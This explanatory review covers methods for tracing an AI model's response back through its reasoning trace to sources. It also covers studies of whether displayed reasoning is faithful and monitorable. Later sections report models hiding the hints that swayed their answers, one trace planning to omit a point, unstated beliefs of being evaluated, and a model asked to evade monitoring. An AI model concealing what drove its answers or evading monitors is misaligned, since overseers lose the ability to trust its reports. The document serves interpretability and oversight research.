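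The interface is a web page that links the text to the pivots, the blocked chunks and their measured effects, so a reviewer can check how each score was calculated. It also shows the model's path as a three-dimensional picture, which Chang describes as qualitative. The scores can narrow down what to read, since the top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total influence in tests on four small models. The analysis took a median of about 12 seconds per example for one of these models, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

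DRTC would need changes before it could supply links for a response. A chunk of 16 tokens can start or end in the middle of a sentence, and all eight pivots may fall outside the sentence the reader points at. A developer could use whole nodes as chunks and place the pivots inside that sentence, for example at "$1,000" and "less" in S1. The scores would then show which nodes the model drew on directly when it wrote those words. Like AttriCoT's single removals, they could still miss a node whose content the model had repeated elsewhere.

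## Tracing a sentence through the reasoning to the source

In the heat pump example, the model needs the electricity price in P3 to work out the ten-year costs in N1 and N2. When it writes S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years), it can copy the $1,000 from N3 without using P3 again. If researchers deleted P3 and left the nodes in place, the probability of S1 might hardly change. But a different price would have changed the nodes and perhaps the conclusion. P3 has *indirect influence* on S1, through the reasoning, and a method that measures only *direct influence* won't detect it.

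In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B look up several facts scattered through a long text, with and without reasoning first. The model answered correctly both ways. They then used an existing method to trace the answers back through the model's internal calculations. When the model had reasoned, its own reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer, leaving little for the source text.

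Pan and colleagues also ranked the input tokens separately and measured what share of the tokens needed for the answer landed in the top 10%. That share fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned. A random ranking would average 10%, so the method had become useless for locating the sources. Its scores may still have been right, since the model probably did take the answer mainly from its reasoning, but they didn't show where the reasoning came from.

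### How CAGE adds up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, calculate indirect influence from direct influence. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), has four steps:

1. Score the direct influence of every piece of text on every later piece, and put the scores in a table with one row for each piece the model wrote. Any scoring method will do, including leave-one-out.
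2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that its shares add up to 1.
4. Multiply the shares along each path from a source to the sentence, and add up the paths.

Suppose removing N3 lowers the log probability of S1 by 1.6, removing P2 lowers it by 0.4, and removing N4 (noise may matter to the user) raises it by 0.3. CAGE sets N4's score to zero and divides the other two scores by their total of 2.0, which gives N3 a 0.8 share of S1 and P2 a 0.2 share. The next table adds invented shares for the other nodes and leaves out the question for simplicity.

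| Text | Direct shares |
|---|---|
| N1: A costs $17,000 over ten years | P1 0.6, P3 0.4 |
| N2: B costs $16,000 over ten years | P2 0.6, P3 0.4 |
| N3: B is $1,000 cheaper | N1 0.5, N2 0.5 |
| S1: B costs about $1,000 less over ten years | N3 0.8, P2 0.2 |

The totals for S1 are:

- **P1:** 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, through N1 and N3.
- **P2:** 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 through N2 and N3, plus the direct 0.2, which makes 0.44.
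- **P3:** 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 through N1 and the same again through N2, which makes 0.32.

Direct attribution to the sources would find only P2. It would miss the price of pump A and the price of electricity.

CAGE calculates the totals for all the texts at once. Let A be a square table, or matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the direct share of text j in text i. The rows for the source passages contain only zeros, because the model did not write them. The matrix of total influence is:

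Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

I is the identity matrix, with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A contains the paths with one link, A² the paths with two, and so on. The sum always ends, because a text cannot influence anything written before it. In this example it ends at A³, since the longest paths have three links.

The row for S1 also gives node totals of 0.8 for N3 and 0.4 each for N1 and N2. These overlap with the source totals because influence from the passages goes through the nodes to reach S1, so only the source totals add up to 1.

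### What CAGE gains and what it assumes

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five ways of scoring direct influence, on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). The tasks were listing some of the facts in a prompt, solving math word problems, and answering MorehopQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning over a passage.

For the math problems, they inserted the filler "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences. They then measured *attribution coverage*, the fraction of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average and 134% at most.

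The improvement varied with the scoring method. When the scores came from removing one sentence at a time, coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. With a method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, CAGE made little difference for three of the four models. Even the best coverage was 0.64, so many relevant sentences still got too much or too little credit. The filler was also easy to recognize as irrelevant, so a better test would use believable distractions, such as the price of a third heat pump.

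Walker and Ewetz also ran a deletion test like AttriCoT's on the prompt sentences. CAGE's ranking did better than direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%. In the abstract, they report average faithfulness gains of up to 40%, but that figure is for coverage.

CAGE makes some strong assumptions to do this. It sets negative scores to zero, which hides text that made a sentence less likely. For example, if the system had also retrieved a review recommending pump A, removing that review might make S1 more likely. CAGE would give the review no weight, even though a buyer would want to know about it.

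Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can be informative, but such scores make the sums unstable. Two negative links multiply to a positive one. Unscaled scores can also grow quickly along a path, so three links of 5 multiply to 125. On MorehopQA, removing the restrictions on sign and scale made the rankings clearly worse when the scores came from deletions. But dropping only the scaling slightly improved the results for a method that combined attention and gradients. The case for scaling is therefore weaker than their conclusion that relaxing either restriction "consistently degrades performance" suggests.

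Scaling also hides how strong the influence was. Removal effects of 0.016 and 0.004 would give N3 and P2 the same shares as effects of 1.6 and 0.4. If the model wrote that Berlin is the capital of Germany almost entirely from memory, CAGE would still give the texts in the model's context shares that add up to 1.0. An interface using CAGE would also need to show the original effects, or a remembered fact could appear to have a source.

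The other assumption, which Walker and Ewetz also acknowledge, is that influence flows linearly. Each node passes on the influence of its sources in fixed proportions, regardless of which part of it a later sentence repeats. Suppose N2 gave both B's purchase price and its ten-year cost, and a response sentence repeated only the purchase price. That figure comes from P2 alone, but CAGE would still assign 40% of N2's influence to the electricity price in P3.

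Experiments can test indirect influence without these assumptions. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers added misleading cues to medical questions and collected reasoning traces that led to the answer the cue suggested. They cut each trace every four sentences, attached everything before the cut to the same question without the cue, and had the model answer 30 times. Any remaining shift toward the suggested answer must have come through the reasoning, because the cue was gone.

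A similar test for the heat pump example would give the model N1 to N3 without the passages and count how often it still wrote S1. The result might not apply to other sentences. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the direct and indirect effects of hints planted in questions. The balance between the two depended on the kind of hint, and it can also vary within a trace. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning steps rely heavily on the prompt at first, then less, and then more again from the middle onward.

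### Speed, signed scores and images

CAGE needs direct scores for every piece of generated text, which takes a lot of computation for a long trace. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, works backward from the response instead. It scores the text that the response drew on, then repeats the process with the reasoning tokens as the next target, weighted by their scores. On each pass, it collects the influence that reaches the input.

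For S1, the first pass would find 0.2 for P2 and 0.8 for N3. The second would trace N3 back to N1 and N2, and the third would reach the passages and give the same totals as CAGE. Pan and colleagues stopped after the second pass in their experiments because that was enough for their tasks, but stopping there in this example would find only P2's direct 0.2. However, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens of output, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. Its scores estimate how much information from a token reaches the output, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a direct causal effect.

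In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the negative scores. They run the same response through the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen source tokens masked. They then use a single backward pass through the model's calculations to divide the difference in the response's log probability among the masked tokens. Tokens with positive scores made the response more likely, and those with negative scores made it less likely. The scores add up to the measured difference, so they also preserve the size of the effect.

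On questions from HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues checked whether all the supporting facts were among the top-ranked 30% of the text. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 85% of the questions and FlashTrace on 75%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 96% and FlashTrace on 58%. The test used only 48 questions, but DeltaTrace also found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace in ten other retrieval tasks on both models.

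A developer would have to choose the target carefully because DeltaTrace keeps the written reasoning the same in both runs. N3 would still contain "$1,000" after the passages were removed, so scoring S1 alone would leave out the passages' effect on that wording. Scoring the reasoning and response together includes this effect, but the result is then no longer specific to one sentence.

For questions about images, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which traces image patches and words together. It adds up all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE, though it scales the scores differently. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer, but a patch showing it ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. The cap's influence had spread over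 many weak paths, through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

VTRACE also masks the image, the text and both together to estimate how much credit to give each, because existing methods tend to rank words above image patches. Yuan and colleagues tested its rankings by restoring the highest-ranked pieces of a masked input and measuring how quickly the response became likely again. Without the multi-step paths, the average score on this test fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

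### Following a claim back through a conversation

An AI agent may use a source many turns before it states a conclusion. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on an earlier turn, in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible based on the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in a booking record. But a single pass of direct attribution gave its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance.

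Tang and colleagues call this failure *provenance collapse*. Their method, Tokengeist, avoids it with a recursive search, meaning that it applies the same procedure to each result:

1. It scores the sentences in all earlier turns for their influence on the claim, and gives each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn came from the user or the system instructions, that path ends. If it is the output of a tool, the search jumps to the turn in which the agent called the tool. If the agent wrote it, the search starts again with that turn as the target.
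4. When the search is complete, it drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a set of 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations in which agents use tools. The conversations come from two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each span has a graph of the turns it depends on, up to 17 links deep. *Source recall* is the share of original sources that a method finds. The *link score* combines precision and recall for the individual links between turns. The table shows averages over four small open models, in percent.

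| Scoring and search | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Link score, ConFETTI | Link score, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, single pass | 33.7 | 15.4 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Attention, recursive | 91.9 | 86.9 | 70.3 | 52.5 |
| Embeddings, single pass | 58.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Embeddings, recursive | 80.7 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 14.7 |

With attention scores, source recall ranged across models from 11% to 38% for a single pass and from 82% to 94% for the recursive search. The number of links between a claim and its source seems to affect recall more than their distance in the text. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the claim, a single pass found 65% of those one link away and 30% of those two or three links away. The recursive search found about 90% of both groups.

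However, a method with high source recall may still reach the right sources by the wrong path. On TauBench, the recursive search found most of the sources, but its link score was only 52.5%. Source recall also ignores extra sources, so a method that listed every user message would score well.

A more basic problem is that MTCABench partly tests text matching. Embeddings only compare texts, yet with recursion they found 76.5% of the sources on TauBench. Language models also made the benchmark's reference graphs, with instructions to include a turn only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without it. Three researchers accepted 95 of 100 graphs sampled from the first version, so the graphs seem sensible. But they record what a claim logically depends on, and Tang and colleagues state that agreement with them does not measure the causes inside the model.

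Tokengeist works on whole turns, but a developer could apply the same search to reasoning nodes. In the heat pump example, the 85% rule would then leave the electricity price out of the trace. N1 draws 0.6 on P1 and 0.4 on P3, and 0.4 is only 67% of 0.6, so the link to P3 would disappear. The link from N2 to P3 would disappear for the same reason. Like the officer's cap, P3 matters a great deal without being the strongest influence on any single step. Its total influence on S1 is greater than P1's.

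### What an interface could show

When a reader points at S1, an interface based on CAGE could highlight N3, then N1 and N2, then the three passages, with thicker lines for larger shares. For P2, it could separate the 0.2 that reached S1 directly from the 0.24 that came through the reasoning. If the model had misread B's price while writing N2, the reader could follow the lines from the wrong total to the passage with the right price, which a single link to N3 would not allow.

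The display should also mark whether each link provides support, because one text can influence another even when the model misreads it. A separate entailment check could test each step against all the texts it draws on, taken together. If the scores are signed, the interface could use another color for text that had a negative influence on the sentence. The percentages need careful labels, since a 44% share for P2 does not mean that P2 makes S1 44% certain.

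Some of these methods are fast enough to use while a reader waits. The times in the next table come from different hardware and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of each method's speed.

| Method | Access to the model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokengeist with attention | Internal states and weights | 0.6 to 1.2 seconds per claim |
| Tokengeist with ContextCite | Probabilities with parts of the context masked | 23 to 70 seconds per claim |
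| FlashTrace | Internal states and weights | Under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens of output |
| DeltaTrace | Internal states and weights | About 11 seconds for 16 examples |
| VTRACE | Internal states and weights | About 0.3 seconds per response |

The amount of computation CAGE requires depends on how it gets its direct scores. With leave-one-out, it would need about as many runs through the model as AttriCoT, one for each piece of text. The system could do these runs once, as soon as the response is complete. The matrix calculation takes little time by comparison, and the resulting table covers every sentence, so highlights could appear immediately when the reader points to one.

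Access is a harder obstacle than speed. A company that runs its own model could use any of these methods, but an outside developer usually cannot get a hosted model's internal states or the probabilities it assigns to an altered context. Tang and colleagues instead have an open model read the finished conversation. All their main TauBench results come from small open models tracing conversations by GPT-4.1. The recursive search also beat a single pass when the open models traced text they had written themselves. But when an open model traces GPT-4.1's text, the result shows what the open model draws on when it processes that text, which may differ from what influenced GPT-4.1. The trace also covers only the recorded text, so if the provider withholds the raw reasoning, the open model has no N1, N2 or N3 to trace through.

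## Whether the displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A link to the reasoning trace can only lead to something the model wrote there. Suppose the user in the heat pump example had mentioned that a relative installs pump B, and this remark tipped the model toward B. If the trace contains only the cost calculation, every link will lead to the costs. N1, N2 and N3 could all be correct without explaining why the model recommended B. Deleting the remark from the question and measuring how the response changes could expose the remark's influence, but a reader who follows links from the response to the nodes would never see that influence.

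The trace can also mislead readers if the response departs from it, or if the model reached its answer before writing most of the trace.

### When the response departs from the trace

If the response follows from the trace, changing the trace's conclusion should change the response. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open models with multiple-choice questions in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They altered the ending of finished traces in one of two ways. A *bare* ending only states that a different option is correct, while an *argued* ending, written by GPT-4o-mini, gives reasons for that option.

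Each model then answered twice from the altered trace. In standard answering, it could write an explanation before its final answer, as models normally do. In immediate answering, it had to choose an option right away. If the two answers differ, the explanation influenced the model's final answer in standard answering.

The table shows results for four of the models on GPQA-Diamond, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. R1-7B and R1-32B are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning, and QwQ was also trained with reinforcement learning.

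| Model | Same answer both ways | Followed bare ending (standard / immediate) | Followed argued ending (standard / immediate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 49% | 23% / 77% | 20% / 39% |
| R1-32B | 67% | 17% / 40% | 43% / 63% |
| OR1 | 67% | 15% / 24% | 28% / 54% |
| QwQ | 84% | 17% / 12% | 21% / 28% |

With one exception in the table, the models followed the altered ending more often when they had to answer immediately. Writing an explanation gave them a chance to depart from it. On 88 easier questions about world facts, the six models gave the same answer both ways 78% to 95% of the time, perhaps because their explanations were shorter.

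In one case, QwQ had to estimate a percentage for people in Tunisia, and the altered trace ended by choosing B, 39%. QwQ chose B when it answered immediately. When it could explain first, it referred to a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, dismissed "39% or higher" and chose A, 24%. That response gives the reader a reason for A, although the trace concluded in favor of B.

A model that departs from an altered ending may still have relied on the trace. Suppose someone changed N3 to "A is $1,000 cheaper" but left N1 and N2 alone. A model that subtracted the two costs again and wrote S1 unchanged would be relying on the earlier lines of the trace but not on the last one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such departures can improve accuracy when a trace reaches the right result and then ends with the wrong one. QwQ usually gave the same answer both ways but seldom the altered one. It may have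 drawn on the unaltered part of the trace or on its own knowledge of the subject, and the test cannot show which.

The comparison between OR1 and R1-32B is more informative because OR1 was made by training R1-32B further with reinforcement learning. Averaged over both endings and both ways of answering, OR1 followed the altered ending 30% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41% for R1-32B. On the easier questions, OR1 followed it 50% of the time and R1-32B 82%. Reinforcement learning may therefore make the response depend less on the trace's conclusion, though this is only one pair of models.

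Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps into the middle of traces, such as a restatement of the question with shifted option labels. They counted a model as consistent if it corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to fit. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' average consistency rates ranged from 46% to 58%. R1-32B was consistent 46% of the time when the shifted labels looked like ordinary reasoning, and 63% when they looked like second thoughts. A plain statement in the middle of a trace can therefore affect the conclusion less than a reader would expect from its content.

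An interface that checked for contradictions could at least detect explicit ones, such as when the last node recommends A and the response recommends B.

### When the answer is settled early

A model can also follow its trace perfectly even though most of the trace has little effect on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses *forced answer completion* to find out when the answer takes shape. After each sentence of a finished trace, the researchers cut off the rest, added the marker that ends the thinking, and had the model answer. This gives the answer the model would have given at every point, including before any reasoning.

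In multiple-choice and numeric questions, the model's forced answer often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back. A second count therefore includes only the changes that lasted. The next table gives these smoothed results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 867 (43% of the trace) |
| Numeric answer | 24% | 1,193 (52%) |
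| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 (57%) |

Across all four tasks, the answer changed on only 32% of queries. The last column apparently covers only traces where the answer changed, since counting the others in full would put the figure for tool choice close to 100%. On harder tests, including competition math and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed.

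The reasoning may have mattered even if the answer did not change. On a question with four options, the model's first guess will sometimes match its final answer by luck, and the reasoning may then give it good grounds for that choice. Forced answers record which option the model picks but not how strongly it prefers that option.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dealt with both problems. They used the same kind of cutting but recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ, in its preferred answer after i sentences. They also dropped every trace in which the model was right without any reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the traces that remained, the reasoning clearly made a difference. They then looked for the sentence with the largest gain:

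gain at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the largest gain in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence mostly stayed near its starting level, jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the *commitment boundary*. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b often reached it after 43% to 68%.

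They then changed selected numbers in traces for competition math problems by up to 5 in either direction and checked whether gpt-oss-20b still reached its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% kept the answer | 95% kept the answer |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary evidently matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Scalena and colleagues left the whole earlier part intact when they changed the later numbers, but when they changed the earlier numbers they removed the later part, leaving the model no second copy of a figure to use. Their conclusion that the later steps have "little to no influence" is also too strong for the bottom row, where changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The wrong numbers may have misled the model even if it didn't need the right ones,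 but that would still mean the later steps can influence the answer.

Sentences after the boundary often begin with words of doubt or rechecking, but in these traces, confidence in the answer hardly changed while the model wrote them. A reader would naturally take such passages as the model testing its answer, and sometimes they may be.

A text-matching program could easily link the response to such a final check, because the check tends to restate the result. If the boundary came earlier, the link would take the reader to the check instead of the step that settled the answer.

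Committing to an answer does not determine every sentence of the response. A model might favor pump B from its first line because B uses less electricity, but it would still have to calculate before it could write "$1,000" in S1. The calculation would explain the figure in S1 but not the choice of pump, and a single link from S1 to N3 would not show that difference. Scalena and colleagues also point out that forced answers are slightly artificial, because the added text pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate. They leave open whether the later steps have other uses, such as helping with a follow-up question.

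### Influences the trace leaves out

To test whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer, researchers usually plant an influence themselves, so they know what the trace should mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note attributing an answer to an expert or to a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so length and detail are not evidence that a trace is complete.

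Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, pairing each question with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates for the first two models are not typical of all reasoning models. Rates also varied by kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of those that appealed to an authority.

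These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases. For appeals to authority, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. A trace may contain a mention that a professor favors B, then reasoning about the question, then the answer B. It is a matter of judgment whether that mention counts as acknowledging the professor's influence or only as describing the question.

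### Influences the response leaves out

A model can also mention an influence in its trace but leave it out of its response. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for this in 10,506 cases from the same experiment, in all of which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A program searched the trace and the response separately for keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" for an appeal to authority.

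| | Keyword in the response | No keyword in the response |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword in the trace** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No keyword in the trace** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the trace referred to the hint and the response did not. The opposite almost never happened. The share with a reference only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate in Young's other study. That model's traces were unusually informative about hints, but its responses left out most of this information.

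The overall figure needs to be interpreted with care because many of the responses were only a letter. GPT-OSS-120B used no hint keywords in its 819 responses, and in an example about media censorship, its whole response was "B". A bare letter omits the hint, but it gives no other reasons either, so readers wouldn't mistake it for an explanation. The traces were also typically thousands of tokens long, which gave words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" many chances to appear for unrelated reasons. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint, which may include mistakes some of the models would have made without it.

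The cases with a written justification are more worrying. In one question about diabetic patients with catheters, a hint pointed to the wrong option, that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for a different option, but its response defended the hinted one by claiming that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so leads to fewer deposits. According to Young, this explanation appears nowhere in the trace. A careful linking program would leave those sentences unlinked, but Hippo's prompt requires a node for every paragraph, so they would be linked to something anyway.

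Another trace, from GPT-OSS-120B, includes a plan not to "explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence of planned concealment. The wording would also fit an attempt to write a clear answer, and one phrase isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Young's suggested cause, which the study did not test, is that training often rewards only the correctness of the final answer, so nothing penalizes a response for leaving out what decided it.

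Hippo's links start from sentences in the response, so if the relative's trade appears in the trace but not in the response, the reader can't highlight its node by pointing at a sentence. An interface could mark the nodes that no sentence links to, especially any that a deletion test shows to be influential. Some of them will be abandoned ideas, but others will be reasons the response left out.

### When the reader sees only a summary

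Except for the hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these experiments used open models, whose raw traces anyone can read. Anthropic and OpenAI do not return the raw traces of their current hosted models. Anthropic provides at most a summary, and says it summarizes to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's system limits what a linking tool could do. Each thinking block comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer sends back unchanged in later turns. Anthropic's servers rebuild the original reasoning from this copy and ignore any text the developer writes into a block that came back empty. Editing such a block in Hippo, or deleting a node to see whether the response changes, would therefore have no effect.

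Asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning in the response does not work reliably. On several recent Claude models, the service may refuse such a request and label it "reasoning_extraction". A newer option, still in testing, shows short progress updates between the model's uses of tools while keeping the reasoning hidden. Anthropic's example is an update that the model has found the cause of a login problem and is about to edit a file. These updates help someone follow the work, but a link to one would lead only to a report on the reasoning.

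Anthropic states that the summaries keep the key ideas, but outside developers cannot check this because the encrypted copy is unreadable. A summary of the heat pump trace might be "Compared ten-year costs; B comes out $1,000 cheaper." That would support S1 as well as N3 does. But if the model had misread a price in N2, the reader could not notice the error from the summary. The summary could also easily omit a passing mention of the relative's trade, since the summarizer must select the key ideas and it is hard to tell from a sentence's text how much it influenced the answer.

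Linking a response to a summary of the model's reasoning still helps readers navigate a long answer. The interface should label the linked text as a summary, because readers who see a first-person line such as "Let me check the price" will otherwise mistake it for the reasoning itself.

### When written reasoning is more informative

Hint experiments may understate how much the displayed reasoning reveals about how an answer was reached, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without calculating or writing anything. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and in a long calculation, writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result later. If it can't solve a problem without writing down such results, the displayed reasoning has to contain a good part of the work.

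*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) as finding that traces become easier to monitor when a task requires several steps of computation. Young cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which argued in 2025 that a trace can be highly informative even if it isn't faithful in every respect.

The studies of early commitment fit this argument better than their titles suggest. Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the reasoning on about three quarters of the numeric questions, which usually require calculation, but on only a third of the multiple-choice ones. Scalena and colleagues found that wrong numbers before the boundary often ruined the answer, as expected if the model was using those numbers. Many traces also contained confident guesses that the model later revised. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same math problem more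 than once, its sets of wrong guesses had a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The traces apparently followed real stages in the solution, rather than just being added to an answer the model already had.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, also support the argument. When asked to evade monitoring, Astra produced written reasoning that was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's better control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still appeared to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed.

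*Monitorability as a Free Gift* contains a result that seems to point the other way. It follows two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. The main measure tests how well a second model, reading the trace, can tell when a hint or similar influence affected the answer:

monitorability = share of influenced cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

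A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced cases and clears 75% of the others would score 0.6. Harder test questions consistently gave lower scores. But most of these tests relied on hints, and a harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use. If anything, a model that can't solve the problem is more likely to use the hint. So difficulty alone doesn't make a trace informative. The task has to be one that the model can solve only by writing out the steps.

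Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance either, and for some combinations of model and subject it fell as test scores rose. The choice of training data had a clearer effect. Extra training on following instructions raised the best average monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju attribute such gains mainly to more uniform output and more attention to the prompt, rather than to a stronger dependence on the trace. A trace can therefore become more useful for detecting a hint without having more influence on the response.

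The argument supports giving some nodes more weight than others when linking. N1 and N2 contain multiplications that a small model would probably get wrong without writing them down. N4 (noise may matter to the user) is a remark that a model could include or omit without affecting the costs. If the response depends on the trace anywhere, it most likely does so at the calculations. But the reason for giving calculations more weight weakens as models improve, because a newer model may not need to write out steps that an older one did, and a leading model in 2026 hardly needs a written trace to compare two heat pumps.

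### What evidence from inside the model could add

If part of the reasoning is not displayed, researchers can look for it in the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict a fact from activations. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model had no clear answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. They took the training labels from their experiments with shortened traces.

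A probe makes it possible to locate the commitment boundary with much less computation, because the program can read the activations while the model writes instead of forcing about 100 answers for a trace of 100 sentences. On a set of math problems, stopping the reasoning once the probe had signaled a final answer for five sentences in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the reasoning tokens. But the probe can signal too early, as it did for 21% of Qwen3-14B's traces on one set of questions outside its training data. It also reproduces any flaws in the forced answers it was trained on.

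An interface with access to activations could use such a probe to draw a line across the tree where the answer settled. A reader who pointed at S1 could then see whether N3 came before or after it. The line would be a helpful addition to a link, but it would not show what caused the model to settle.

Other tools try to translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first turns activations into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them.

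Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this. A link to the trace could not have revealed that belief. Other methods supported these findings, which was necessary because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations and does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The descriptions are also written by a language model, so they need testing just as reasoning nodes do. Even if the activations contain a piece of information, the model may not have used it for a particular sentence. To show that it did, researchers would still have to change the activations and measure the effect.

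A full account of how a model arrived at a sentence would remove the need for this piecemeal evidence, but such an account now seems less likely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now favors work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

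Lindsey is more optimistic about turning activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When Anthropic first showed Claude's thinking publicly, it already warned that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss".

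People reading a hosted model's answers can't run any of these tests themselves, but a provider could run them and attach the results to its links. For example, it could mark a node that came after the answer had settled, or a sentence for which the internal evidence and the written reasoning disagree. Each mark would require answering only one narrow question about one sentence, and current methods can do that far better than they can explain the whole response.
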